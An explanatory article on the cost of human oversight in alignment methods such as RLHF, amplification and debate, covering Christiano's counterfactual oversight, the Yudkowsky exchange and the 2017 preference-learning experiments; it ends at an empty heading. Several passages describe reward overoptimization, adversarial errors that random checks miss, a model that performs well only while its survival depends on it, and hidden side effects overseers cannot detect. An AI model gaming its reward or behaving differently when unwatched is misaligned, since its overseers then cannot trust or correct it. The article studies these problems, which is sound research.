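# Human oversight labor as the main cost of prosaic alignment methods

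## What human oversight is and what makes it costly

Prosaic alignment is the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend when developers build those systems with known machine-learning methods and no new insight into how intelligence works. Its best-known methods are reward modeling, amplification and debate, which all train models on people's judgments of how well a model has done. Human oversight labor is the time people spend, paid or unpaid, judging, comparing, correcting or specifying what a model does. It is slow and expensive, and since about 2015 the researchers who favor these methods have looked for ways to use less of it.

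### Why a person has to judge

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. At each step the model observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training changes the model so that it collects more reward over time. The model's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, which gives each possible action a probability based on everything observed so far. Researchers often call the model itself the policy.

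A video game's score can serve as the reward for training, but most of what people want done has no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Its designer would have to define success as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear how to write that function. A rough version is easy enough to write, but a system trained on it often learns to score well without doing what the designer wanted.

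A year later, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by where a training signal can come from. A program can supply the signal for winning at Go. A person has to supply it for driving well, either by demonstrating or by judging the machine's driving. They saw no clear source for designing a transit system or setting economic policy, because one person can neither do the task nor take in enough of it to judge, and the results take years to show.

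A person who can judge a system's behavior could in principle reward it directly. In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues ruled this out because the learning systems of the time needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and a person would have had to watch all of it. They estimated that the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude. The main prosaic methods are different ways of using a limited number of human judgments.

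Reward modeling starts from people's judgments of a sample of the model's outputs, often as preference labels (one label records that a person found one output better than another), and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. The policy then trains against the reward model's scores, so human judgment reaches it secondhand, through the data from which the reward model learned. (With reinforcement learning as the second step, the usual name for the whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.)

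In amplification, a person splits a hard question into smaller ones, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines those answers to answer the original question. The model then learns to reproduce the final answer. Human judgment is needed to choose the subquestions and combine the answers.

Debate trains two models to argue for opposing answers and rewards each for winning. A person then reads the exchange and decides which side gave the more true and useful information.

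All of these proposals were designed to save human labor by having people train a model that then does most of the judging. With a separate reward model, people need not give feedback on every interaction, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) counted as an advantage. The amplification paper trained a "human predictor" to stand in for the expert. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) noted that human time is expensive and proposed that a learned predictor judge most debates. They expected the predictor to need less data than the debaters because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. For amplification and debate, the saving was still an expectation in 2018. The amplification experiments used a hand-written program in place of the person, and the judge in the debate paper's machine-learning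 experiment was an image classifier.

### Four figures

Four figures describe what such a method costs in human labor: the number of judgments, the time each one takes, the pay per hour, and the share of total training cost that the resulting bill makes up. The first three simply multiply:

cost = number of judgments × hours per judgment × pay per hour

An illustration, with invented but plausible amounts, shows how far the bill can move while the number of judgments stays the same.

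| | Short check | Long expert check |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs judged | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Time per judgment | 5 minutes | 5 hours |
| Pay per hour | $30 | $100 |
| Total working time | about 83,000 hours | 5,000,000 hours |
| Bill | $2.5 million | $500 million |

The second bill is 200 times the first, because each check takes 60 times as long and the hourly pay is a little over three times as high. Five million hours of checking would also take about 2,500 people working full time for a year, all with the expertise to earn $100 an hour.

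The lowest prices paid in practice are far below the price of the short check. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech detection on TikTok, workers on the crowdsourcing platform Prolific labeled 5,000 comments at £9 an hour. The labels cost $416 in total, or about 8 cents each. A quarter of that was the platform's fee, and the rest paid for under twenty seconds of work per comment. Comparing two chatbot answers takes longer, and *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of one comparison at about $1.30.

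The number of judgments needed depends on sample efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from each one. Leike and colleagues treated this as an open question about generalization. A reward model could learn the correct reward from unlimited data of the right kind, but they asked whether it could get close enough with the data that people can label within a realistic budget.

The time each judgment takes depends on the task. Leike and colleagues assumed that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behavior. If so, people can train a model on work they couldn't do themselves. They conceded that judging the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as finding it, but thought the assumption holds again if the user also wants an explanation. Even when evaluation is easier, it can take a long time. One of their examples is a model that writes a fantasy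 novel, which a person has to read to judge.

The share of total cost is the hardest of the four figures to determine, because it depends on what the total includes. For a small model, the labels cost far more than everything else. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) put human annotation at 50 cents to a dollar per example, while fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a graphics processor that rented for $1.75. At those rates, labeling the 10,000 examples would cost $5,000 to $10,000.

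Outsiders can only estimate what companies spend on human data for the largest models. Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimated that the main data-labeling firms' combined 2024 revenue was about 3.1 times the computing cost of the final training runs of six leading models. The comparison is rough because labeling firms also have other customers, and the computing figure leaves out data centers and all the research before the final run. Labeling would be a smaller share of a broader total. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models*, which covers models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, attributed 47–67% of development cost to hardware, 29–49% to research staff and the remaining few percent to energy, with no category for purchased human data.

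### The scalable oversight problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave the problem of costly human judgment its standard name, "scalable oversight". The paper lists it as one of five practical problems that could lead to accidents with machine-learning systems. In this problem, the designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way to check it, such as asking a person, but checking is too expensive to do often. The system then has to extrapolate from a few samples, and may do so badly.

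"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. The objective that matters might be how happy the user would be after examining the result closely for a few hours. No one can spend that long on every training example, so training has to rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. These signals diverge from the real objective in the cases that matter most. For example, a robot that throws out stray phones along with the candy wrappers leaves no visible dirt on the floor, but the user would be unhappy to lose the phones.

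Amodei and colleagues suggested studying the problem as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of occasions but is evaluated on all of them. The simplest approach would ignore the unlabeled occasions and learn very slowly. A better agent would use the rare true rewards to learn which easy-to-obtain signals it can rely on, and when. The cleaning robot could learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the detailed evaluation fairly well, and later that visible dirt is a predictor that is even easier to obtain. They also saw a safety benefit. Hiding a mess under the rug breaks the link between the user's reaction and the true reward, so an agent that needs that link has a reason not to do it. As a first experiment, they proposed showing the reward on a random 10% of episodes in a simple control task and testing whether the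 agent learns nearly as fast as it does when it sees the reward on every episode.

The 2016 problem was about the cost of human oversight, but later writers often use "scalable oversight" to mean something else. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills the task requires, which sounds more like a limit on human ability than on budget. In a 2024 essay, *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the amplification paper, argued for returning to the question of cost. In the cases he considered central, people could understand any given action of the AI if they investigated it for long enough, but the AI takes too many actions for them to do this every time, so the problem depends on the budget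 of human labor per action. He found it implausible that the first dangerous systems, not much smarter than people, would do things that no one could assess with a whole project's budget, but quite plausible that their actions would be too subtle to assess with the budget available for each one.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that people can judge hard examples poorly even with perfect information and plenty of time. This is the main reason to doubt that cost is the only limit on human oversight, because no amount of money would produce a good judgment in those cases. Cost still matters for the tasks, probably a large class, where more hours of work lead to a better answer.

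### Too few judgments, or too late

Oversight can run short in two ways, which Shlegeris's essay describes in terms of throughput and latency. Throughput is too low when the budget doesn't buy enough judgments of the required quality, and latency is too high when the judgments arrive too late to be useful.

The worked example has both problems. A developer with $2.5 million can buy a million short checks or 5,000 long ones, and 5,000 may be too few to train on. This is a throughput problem, which more money can solve. The other problem is delay. If training needs a hundred successive batches of judgments, the short checks delay it by a little over eight hours in total, even with enough reviewers to check a whole batch at once. The long checks delay it by 500 hours, or about three weeks around the clock, and hiring more reviewers doesn't help unless several of them can divide up a single output.

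Reward models need fresh batches of labels because the policy keeps changing. A reward model is reliable on outputs like those it was trained on, but the policy produces different ones as training continues. Leike and colleagues reported from early experiments that an agent trained against a frozen reward model learns to exploit it, so the predicted reward rises while the true reward falls. This effect is now known as overoptimization. If people keep labeling outputs from the current policy, known as on-policy labeling, they can notice the exploit and correct the reward model. Leike and colleagues warned that getting this feedback in time could be prohibitively expensive, and hoped that the agent would learn to request it only when unsure.

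Latency is a bigger problem when a person has to approve an action before it happens. Amodei and colleagues considered having people check a learning agent's risky actions, but saw that the agent might take too many for human review to be practical, or take them too fast for anyone to judge. Ten years later, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same difficulty with AI agents that work on their own and act faster than a person can review.

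### Why the price mattered

The cost of human oversight worried safety researchers more because developers could instead train on whatever signal was cheap. Leike and colleagues therefore required any solution to let developers train an aligned agent with no penalty in cost or performance compared with other ways of training, so that nobody has an incentive to build an unaligned one. Irving and colleagues likewise wanted safe approaches to be competitive with unsafe ones. Paul Christiano, a co-author of both the debate paper and *Concrete Problems*, went further and argued that the cost of oversight could be made small.

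Whether oversight costs too much depends on the other costs of training a model. Epoch AI projected that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if costs kept growing as they had since 2016. For a billion-dollar run, the short checks would add $2.5 million, or 0.25%, which a developer would hardly notice. The long checks would add $500 million, or 50%, and a developer who skipped them could spend that money on a larger model.

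Human judgment has commercial value as well as safety value, which weakens the argument somewhat. A model that does what people ask is easier to sell, and if Zhu and Kang are even roughly right, developers already pay heavily for human data for commercial reasons. The pressure to economize is likely to fall on judgments that customers wouldn't notice were missing, such as five hours spent looking for a subtle flaw in code that appears to work.

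## Christiano's argument that oversight could be made cheap

Paul Christiano made this argument in blog posts from around 2015 and 2016, while he was a doctoral student in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks, supported *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* with a grant. In the posts, Christiano reasons informally about what oversight would cost if learning systems became good enough. He and colleagues ran the first experimental test in 2017.

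### Feedback that goes out of date

Once people have labeled a set of photographs, developers can train any number of image classifiers on the labels. In his post *Efficient feedback*, Christiano explained why the work of oversight usually can't be reused this way. For example, people could write good answers for a question-answering system to imitate, but imitation gives no credit to any other answer, and it teaches the system to answer as a person would even where it could do better. Scoring the answers the system actually gives would be more useful, but those scores are of little use for training a different system, and they go out of date as the same system changes.

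Christiano thought that more human involvement tended to make AI systems easier to control, so the expense was greatest for the methods he favored. The expense was also holding up research. He knew of no work that used human feedback to train models to explain their own decisions, and the cost of the feedback seemed to him a main reason.

Christiano suggested three remedies. One is to train an evaluator, which would now be called a reward model, alongside the question-answering system. He wasn't sure whether it should give absolute scores or compare answers, but he saw an advantage in comparisons. Scoring has to become stricter as the system improves to stay useful, while comparisons need no adjustment.

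Another remedy is active learning, in which people judge only the cases where their judgment would teach the system most. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) reports Christiano's example of a phone that interrupts a call with a calendar reminder. The phone has never done this before and can't tell whether it was a mistake, so it sends the case to an evaluator, who asks the owner.

The last is semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labeled examples with many unlabeled ones. Researchers were already studying both active and semi-supervised learning, but usually for problems where all labeled data is scarce. Christiano expected to have plenty of ordinary labeled data but few judgments of the current system's behavior.

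### A fixed extra cost

In *AI control on the cheap*, also on Arbital, he aimed for an aligned system to cost only a modest fixed amount more than an unaligned one, no matter how hard the task or how capable the AI. An extra $10 million would add 10% to the cost of a $100 million system and 1% to that of a $1 billion system. In the slides of *Scalable AI control* (2017), he gave the same reason as Leike and colleagues for keeping the extra cost low, which is that developers would otherwise have an incentive to skimp on alignment. He also wanted aligned systems to remain nearly as efficient as unaligned ones when AI methods improved.

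The argument starts from the difference between training a system and using it. Christiano imagined people spending several hours judging a decision that the system made in a minute, using answers to hundreds of questions they had asked equally capable AI assistants. This would be far too slow to do for every decision, but the judgments serve only as training data. Once the system has learned from them, it can act without waiting for anyone.

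Christiano called the arrangement counterfactual oversight, and *Human in the counterfactual loop* describes how it works. Whenever the system needs a person's view, it flips a coin that comes up heads with a small probability, such as 0.001%. On heads, a person studies the case and gives feedback, perhaps long after the event. Either way, the system predicts what the person would say if consulted and acts on the prediction. This also deals with delay, since nobody has to judge at the machine's speed. The overseer could even be a large group of people or a whole democracy.

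The cases to check have to be chosen at random, after the system has acted. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains that if the system can't foresee which decisions people will check, the checked decisions can't differ noticeably from the others. A system that behaves well on the checked cases must therefore behave well in general, except for rare failures that random checks miss.

Good behavior here means behavior that the overseers would rate highly. Call their score A and the real value of the action V. Christiano requires A and V to have the same expected value, given all the information available to the system, for every action it could take. Choosing the action with the highest expected A is then the same as choosing the one with the highest expected V. The overseers can make mistakes, provided that the system can't predict them. He thought the condition realistic because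 the overseers would have far more time than the system, and help from assistants just as capable, but he admitted that no theory existed to make this part of the argument precise.

The remaining cost is collecting the judgments. Christiano expected developers to go on using whatever cheap signals they already had, such as how much money a trading system earned. Developers would then need human judgments only to teach systems what people want beyond success at the task. He held that how hard this is to learn does not depend on how hard the task is, so he hoped the extra cost would stay fixed as systems became more capable.

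Christiano didn't think the extra cost of alignment had to be zero. He suspected that society can coordinate well enough for an aligned system to cost 10% more, or even twice as much, without disaster. He still recommended aiming for zero, because he expected many designs with seemingly minor inefficiencies to turn out to be completely impractical.

### Correcting a cheap prediction

Christiano supported his optimism about training data with a simple formula that gives a reward for every episode (one attempt at the task) in reinforcement learning. A is the score a person would give the episode after careful judgment, and A′ is a trained model's prediction of that score, which takes almost no effort to produce. A person judges only a randomly chosen fraction ε of the episodes.

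- reward in every episode: A′
- added in the judged fraction ε: (A − A′)/ε

Dividing by ε makes each correction large enough to stand in for all the episodes that nobody judged. For any one episode, the expected reward is

A′ + ε × (A − A′)/ε = A

so on average the system receives the reward that a person would have given, even if the predictor is poor. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. Suppose the predictor gives a score of 1 to a type of answer that a person would score 0, and people judge one episode in a hundred. Ninety-nine such answers earn 1 each. The hundredth earns 1 + (0 − 1)/0.01, which is −99. The total is zero, exactly what a hundred human judgments would have given.

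The price of this saving is noise. The correction is usually zero and occasionally very large, and a system learns more slowly from rewards that jump about. The usual measure of the noise is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The mean of the correction is A − A′, and the mean of its square is ε × (A − A′)²/ε², or (A − A′)²/ε. Subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance:

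(A − A′)²/ε − (A − A′)² = (A − A′)² × (1 − ε)/ε

If δ is the predictor's root-mean-square error over all episodes, the average added variance is δ²(1 − ε)/ε. When ε is small, this is about δ²/ε, so halving the error lets people judge a quarter as many episodes for the same added variance. Christiano proposed the more cautious rule of setting ε roughly equal to δ. The added variance is then about δ, so a better predictor reduces both the variance and the number of episodes people judge.

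For a run of one million episodes, with scores from 0 to 1 and judgments at $10 each, the rule gives these costs:

| Predictor's typical error (δ) | Share judged (ε) | Judgments | Cost | Added variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no predictor | 100% | 1,000,000 | $10 million | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 100,000 | $1 million | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 10,000 | $100,000 | 0.01 |

Scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of about 0.08. With an error of 0.1, the noise is about as large as the real differences between episodes, and with an error of 0.01 it is about an eighth as large. The saving matters more when judgments are expensive. If each judgment took an expert five hours, judging 1% of the episodes would cut the cost from $500 million to $5 million, or half a percent of the cost of a billion-dollar training run.

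The extra cost isn't fixed if ε stays at 1%, because ten times as many episodes then need ten times as many judgments. To do better, the developer has to keep improving the predictor and lower ε along with its error. If that error shrank with the square root of the amount of data, as statistical errors often do, a run a hundred times as long would need about 22 times as many judgments. The cost of the judgments would still grow, but it would be a shrinking share of the total. The table also leaves out any judgments that people must make before the run to train a predictor that accurate.

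### Semi-supervised reinforcement learning and ALBA

Amodei and colleagues, including Christiano, gave the name semi-supervised reinforcement learning to the problem of learning from a reward that is visible in only a few episodes. The formula is a simple way to tackle this problem. Christiano thought that a sufficiently good semi-supervised learner wouldn't need the formula, because it would learn on its own how the unjudged episodes relate to the judged ones.

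He needed such a learner for ALBA, his 2016 proposal for building an aligned version of a reinforcement learning system. Christiano's slides set it out in rounds. An expert first trains a weak agent, by demonstration or feedback. The expert and the agent then work together, taking longer than the agent would alone, in order to reach better decisions than the agent can. This slower team trains the next, stronger agent, which joins the expert for the following round, and so on. (The team of a person and AI assistants is the idea he later developed as amplification.)

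ALBA raises the cost of judgment in two ways. The overseer is slow by design, because a person consults an AI system many times before each judgment. Each round also replaces the previous round's agent, so feedback has to be collected again. Ten rounds of a million episodes each, at $10 a judgment, would cost $100 million if the overseers judged every episode and $1 million if they judged 1%. These sums leave out the computing cost of the assistants, which would grow as the agents did. ALBA therefore can't be competitive unless each agent learns from a small sample of judgments.

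Christiano didn't claim to have solved this. The slides list semi-supervised learning under "many problems to solve", along with making learning robust and ensuring that the expert and agent outperform the agent alone while remaining aligned. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* points out that ALBA can align only systems that work through learning, a limit Christiano had acknowledged. If rivals get their results from search or logic that is hard to learn, an ALBA system might be cheap to oversee and still fall behind.

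### What the predictor gets wrong

The reduction in oversight labor depends entirely on δ, the predictor's error on the policy's current behavior. δ can change as the policy changes, so if overoptimization has set in, an error of 0.01 on last week's outputs is weak evidence of the error on this week's.

Suppose the policy starts producing, in a tenth of episodes, a kind of output that the predictor scores 1 and a person would score 0. The predictor's typical error jumps from 0.01 to about 0.32. If people still judge 1% of episodes, the added variance rises a thousandfold, from 0.01 to about 10. The reward is still correct on average, so the policy will eventually learn to stop, but it has to learn from a much noisier signal. Following Christiano's rule would now mean judging 32% of episodes, which would raise the cost per million episodes from $100,000 to $3.2 million. The cost falls again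 once the predictor learns to score these outputs correctly, and rises when the policy finds another kind that the predictor gets wrong.

Random checks do at least reveal a mistake this common, since each one compares the prediction with a person's score for a current output. But they can miss rare mistakes. A predictor that is perfect except in one episode in 10,000, where it predicts 1 for an output a person would score 0, also has a typical error of 0.01. A million episodes contain about 100 of these failures. People who judge 1% of the episodes will see one failure on average, and there is a 37% chance that they will see none.

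Christiano recognized this danger. In *AI control on the cheap*, he wrote that a strong agent might need very little training data in principle, and that the minimum amount of oversight depends on adversarial errors, meaning errors that could come at the worst possible moments. *Handling adversarial errors* (Christiano, 2016) estimates the effect. If people check 1% of decisions, the system makes on average 99 bad decisions that nobody sees for each one that someone catches and it can learn from. A guarantee of at most ten observed mistakes therefore allows about a thousand bad decisions. He called this the biggest reason to keep a substantial probability of oversight.

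He also showed how badly random checks can miss an error. In his example, a person asks a system whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd, and checks the answer by asking the same question about each half of the range. The person then picks one half at random and checks it the same way, until only a single number is left to test by hand. If the system is wrong only about whether 1 is prime, its final answer is wrong. But the random path leads to 1 only once in 8,000 tries, so the system will probably keep making the mistake for thousands of attempts.

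The error in that example is accidental, but Christiano also considered models that make deliberate errors, a scenario he called outlandish. Training keeps whatever model performs well, and a model could perform well because it has something like a survival instinct and recognizes that good performance is how it survives. Such a model might behave differently as soon as its survival no longer depended on its score.

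His preferred answer was to build systems that can withstand a few bad failures, and to find a way to direct attention to the cases most likely to be surprising. This is harder than ordinary active learning, which selects cases where the model is uncertain, because the most damaging errors are those the predictor makes with high confidence.

*Handling adversarial errors* also weakens the claim that oversight costs nothing in operation. In it, Christiano argued that no training set covers everything a system will meet, so developers can never declare training finished, and any guarantee about the number of mistakes requires feedback to continue after release. The system still wouldn't have to wait for a person, but someone would have to pay for the judgments. If a service made a billion decisions a day and people checked 0.001% of them, it would need 10,000 judgments a day. At $10 each, these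 would cost about $36 million a year, and on average 100,000 bad decisions of a given kind would still get through for each one that a person saw.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Several readers doubted that the extra cost could be so low. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has long argued that alignment is much harder than Christiano thinks. His *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) criticized the work that grew out of ALBA and included Christiano's replies.

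As Yudkowsky understood the plan, models would learn to imitate people who each worked for a single day, because nobody could afford enough examples of people working for a month. He doubted that any number of these one-day workers could do advanced research together. He also doubted that even one-day examples were affordable, because the AI doing the imitating might be untrustworthy. To get around this problem, Christiano had once described training a million varied predictors of human behavior, in the hope that at least one was honest, and testing them against real people wherever they disagreed.

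Yudkowsky estimated how many tests that would take. If a dishonest predictor could corrupt the whole system by tampering with one message in a million, it would have to shift only a millionth of its probability away from what people really say. Each comparison with a real person would then count against it by only about one part in a million. He figured that seven million samples would be needed for odds of a thousand to one against a single dishonest predictor, and 14 million to be safe with a million predictors in the pool. Each sample is a day of someone's work, so at $100 an hour for eight hours a day, 14 million samples would cost about $11 billion.

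This calculation is a more extreme version of the example with a hundred rare failures among a million episodes, and its rate of tampering is also invented. Christiano replied that, under plausible assumptions, a small constant number of samples per bad predictor should be enough, and that needing a million people wouldn't rule the scheme out. He didn't prove the smaller number. By then he had become pessimistic about the million-predictor scheme for other reasons, and he put more hope in verifying models and making their inner workings transparent.

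Running a million predictors would also take about a million times as much computation, and both men agreed that this made the scheme unworkable. Yudkowsky said he could be interested in a scheme with a roughly 20-fold slowdown, while Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed".

Yudkowsky's other main objection would hold even if judgments were free. It is often easy to check that a piece of work does what was asked, but much harder to check that it does nothing else. His example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also manipulates the computer's memory to send out cellphone signals. A developer who cares only about the cube can train on whether it comes out solved, which anyone can confirm, while a careful developer first has to solve the new problem of checking what else the program does. Yudkowsky thought it extremely plausible that difficulties of this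 kind would add up to two extra years of development.

This objection is to the condition that A and V look the same to the system. Christiano's formula brings the average reward to A, the overseers' score, so if the overseers can't detect the hidden signals, more judgments won't help. Christiano accepted that the problem was real and proposed using an overseer smarter than the system under review, with some access to that system's internal reasoning. He said that if this proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

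In a comment on Arbital, Yudkowsky worried that he and Christiano might not be able to test their disagreement before the stage at which failure is disastrous. If a simple system misbehaved, Christiano could answer that a more powerful predictor would fix it, and Yudkowsky could discount a toy model's perfect behavior because its test problems were the same as its training problems. In the 2018 exchange, Christiano suggested looking for simple, concrete tasks on which their intuitions differed and running the experiments.

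## Learning a reward from clips of games and robots

To test how far human labor could be reduced, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google trained agents on seven Atari games and eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward, without letting the agents see the reward. Each task still had a built-in reward, so the researchers could measure how much worse an agent did when it learned from people instead. They also removed other clues to the goal. For example, they blacked out the score on the game screen and stopped ending episodes when a robot fell over, because that would have shown the agent that falling was bad.

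### How the method works

Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy plays the game or moves the robot, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from this behavior and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell".
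3. The reward model trains on these comparisons, and the updated model goes back to the first process.

The agent keeps practicing while people compare clips. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores. They used clips because a single frame shows too little, and they picked the shortest length that people could judge efficiently. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole episodes. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as those researchers, with less than ten times as much human time.

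To learn a reward from comparisons, the method uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let R₁ be the sum of the rewards that the reward model predicts for every step of clip 1, and R₂ the same sum for clip 2. The model then predicts the person's choice:

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If R₁ is 2 and R₂ is 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers clip 1 is 73%. If the two sums are equal, it is 50%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the sums, as in chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

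Training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss, added up over all comparisons, as small as possible:

loss = −[μ₁ × log P(person prefers clip 1) + μ₂ × log P(person prefers clip 2)]

Here μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the person chose clip 1, the reverse if they chose clip 2, and both are ½ for a tie. The system discards pairs marked "can't tell". In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose clip 1 and 1.31 if they chose clip 2, so a surprising answer changes the reward model more. The person never has to point out which moment in a clip was good, because the reward model learns this from many comparisons.

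People sometimes press the wrong key even when the right answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that any answer is random, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. Without this limit, one wrong answer about a pair in which one clip is much better could produce a very large loss and distort the model.

They trained three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their predictions after putting them on the same scale. They also used this ensemble to choose which clips people saw. The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each model predict the person's choice, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. For example, a pair that the three models rated at 10%, 50% and 90% would go to a person before one that all three rated at 50%. This is a simple form of the active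 learning that Christiano had recommended in his blog posts.

### What a few hours of labeling achieved

On the simulated robots, agents trained with 700 human labels did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained with 1,400 labels from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behavior that usually leads to success. Human labels were between half as useful as the program's and equally useful, depending on the task, except on a four-legged robot. There they were more useful, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

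The Atari results were mixed. The researchers collected 5,500 human labels per game, which often worked about as well as 3,300 labels from the program. On the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress toward passing another car, and the agent outperformed one trained on the true score with the same kind of algorithm. On Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On Space Invaders and Breakout, even agents trained on the program's labels never matched those trained on the true score. Each human result comes from a single training run, so small differences are weak evidence.

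These tests were also easier than teaching a goal that nobody has written down, because the contractors who labeled the clips worked from instructions based on a reward the researchers already knew. For the hopping robot, the instructions identified the joint to watch and ranked moving right first and height second. For the Atari games, contractors first had to play for five minutes.

The researchers therefore also tried behaviors with no built-in reward. They taught the hopping robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour, and a two-legged robot to run on one leg with 800. They used about 1,300 comparisons to teach an Enduro agent to keep level with other cars. In these cases they did the labeling themselves and judged success by watching the results.

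Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, for a total of 30 minutes to five hours per task. According to the paper by Christiano and colleagues, people judged less than 1% of the agent's experience, while its abstract on the conference's page gives about 0.1%. The Atari numbers fit the higher figure better. Fifty million steps of play would last about 926 hours, and 5,500 pairs of 1.7-second clips last about five hours, or 0.55% of that.

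Christiano and colleagues estimated that their method cut the human interaction required by a factor of roughly 1,000. On Atari, the reduction was about 180-fold measured by the footage people watched, and about 9,000-fold compared with asking for a judgment at every step.

### Why the labels had to keep coming

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. One version, which collected all its labels at the start on clips from an untrained agent, performed poorly. On Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. An untrained Pong player loses nearly every point, so the reward model probably learned from the early clips that losing is bad but learned little about winning.

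The researchers concluded that people generally need to give feedback throughout training. This was early evidence for Christiano's claim that judgments go out of date as a system changes, and the same problem later appeared as overoptimization in language reward models. In the Atari runs, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels so that new behavior would carry enough weight.

The need for new labels did fall as training went on. The researchers collected 500 comparisons before an Atari run started, then reduced the labeling rate roughly in proportion to 5 million/(T + 5 million), where T is the number of steps so far. On that schedule, a run ten times as long would need a little less than twice as many labels, so the human share of the cost would shrink much as Christiano had hoped. But the researchers fixed the schedule in advance and didn't test it on longer runs, where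 there might be too few new labels late in training to correct a new exploit in time.

Labels stay useful longer when the data doesn't change. In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a fixed record of past behavior, so the clips that people judged remain representative. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reused human-labeled sets of 100 to 500 clip pairs that other researchers had collected two years earlier. But a policy trained this way can't learn much about situations missing from the record.

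### Getting more from each label

A choice between two clips conveys at most one bit of information, so someone who makes a thousand choices an hour provides at most about a thousand bits. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) estimate that a person actually provides only a few hundred bits per hour. They found that adding recordings of a person playing typically halved the human time needed to reach the same performance. On Qbert, recordings plus 1,100 labels beat 6,800 labels without recordings. Most of these tests used simulated labels.

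In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people also choose from a list of reasons for each preference, so that the reward model learns more from each judgment.

Another way to save labels is to avoid collecting them while the agent is untrained, when it mostly flails about and comparing two clips reveals little. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) first had the agent explore without feedback, rewarding it for reaching unfamiliar states, so that the first clips people compared showed varied and coherent behavior. They also stored the agent's past experience and rescored all of it whenever the reward model changed, so the agent could keep learning from it.

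With 1,400 simulated labels, Lee and colleagues' agents performed as well as agents trained on the true reward on three walking and running tasks. The 2017 method, updated with a newer learning algorithm, did worse than the same method trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 labels. Lee and colleagues also taught a hopping robot to do a backflip with 50 human comparisons, compared with 900 in 2017. In both studies, the researchers made the comparisons themselves.

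Simulated labels became the norm partly because of cost. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, wanted a benchmark for comparing methods quickly and found real human input too expensive, so they simulated teachers who make various kinds of mistakes. Simulated labels are still in use. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) describes the 2017 reward model as the standard design and tests its method on scripted labelers, with 16% or 28% of their labels altered.

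Real people can be harder to learn from. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) argues that it is reasonable to ask someone for about a hundred labels but not for thousands. In its experiments, people often struggled with the questions the algorithms chose, and they made mistakes. Trained on their labels, PEBBLE made some progress on closing a door but completely failed to close a window.

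Since about 2025, robotics researchers have increasingly used vision-language models, which take in both images and text, to judge the clips. *Preference VLM* (2025) uses one to reduce human feedback, while in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) a model provides all the labels, in some tests by ranking several clips at once. Each query still takes computation, and the model sometimes gives no preference, so *SPEAR* (2026) selects pairs that the model is likely to be able to judge as well as pairs that would be informative.

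### Choosing what to label

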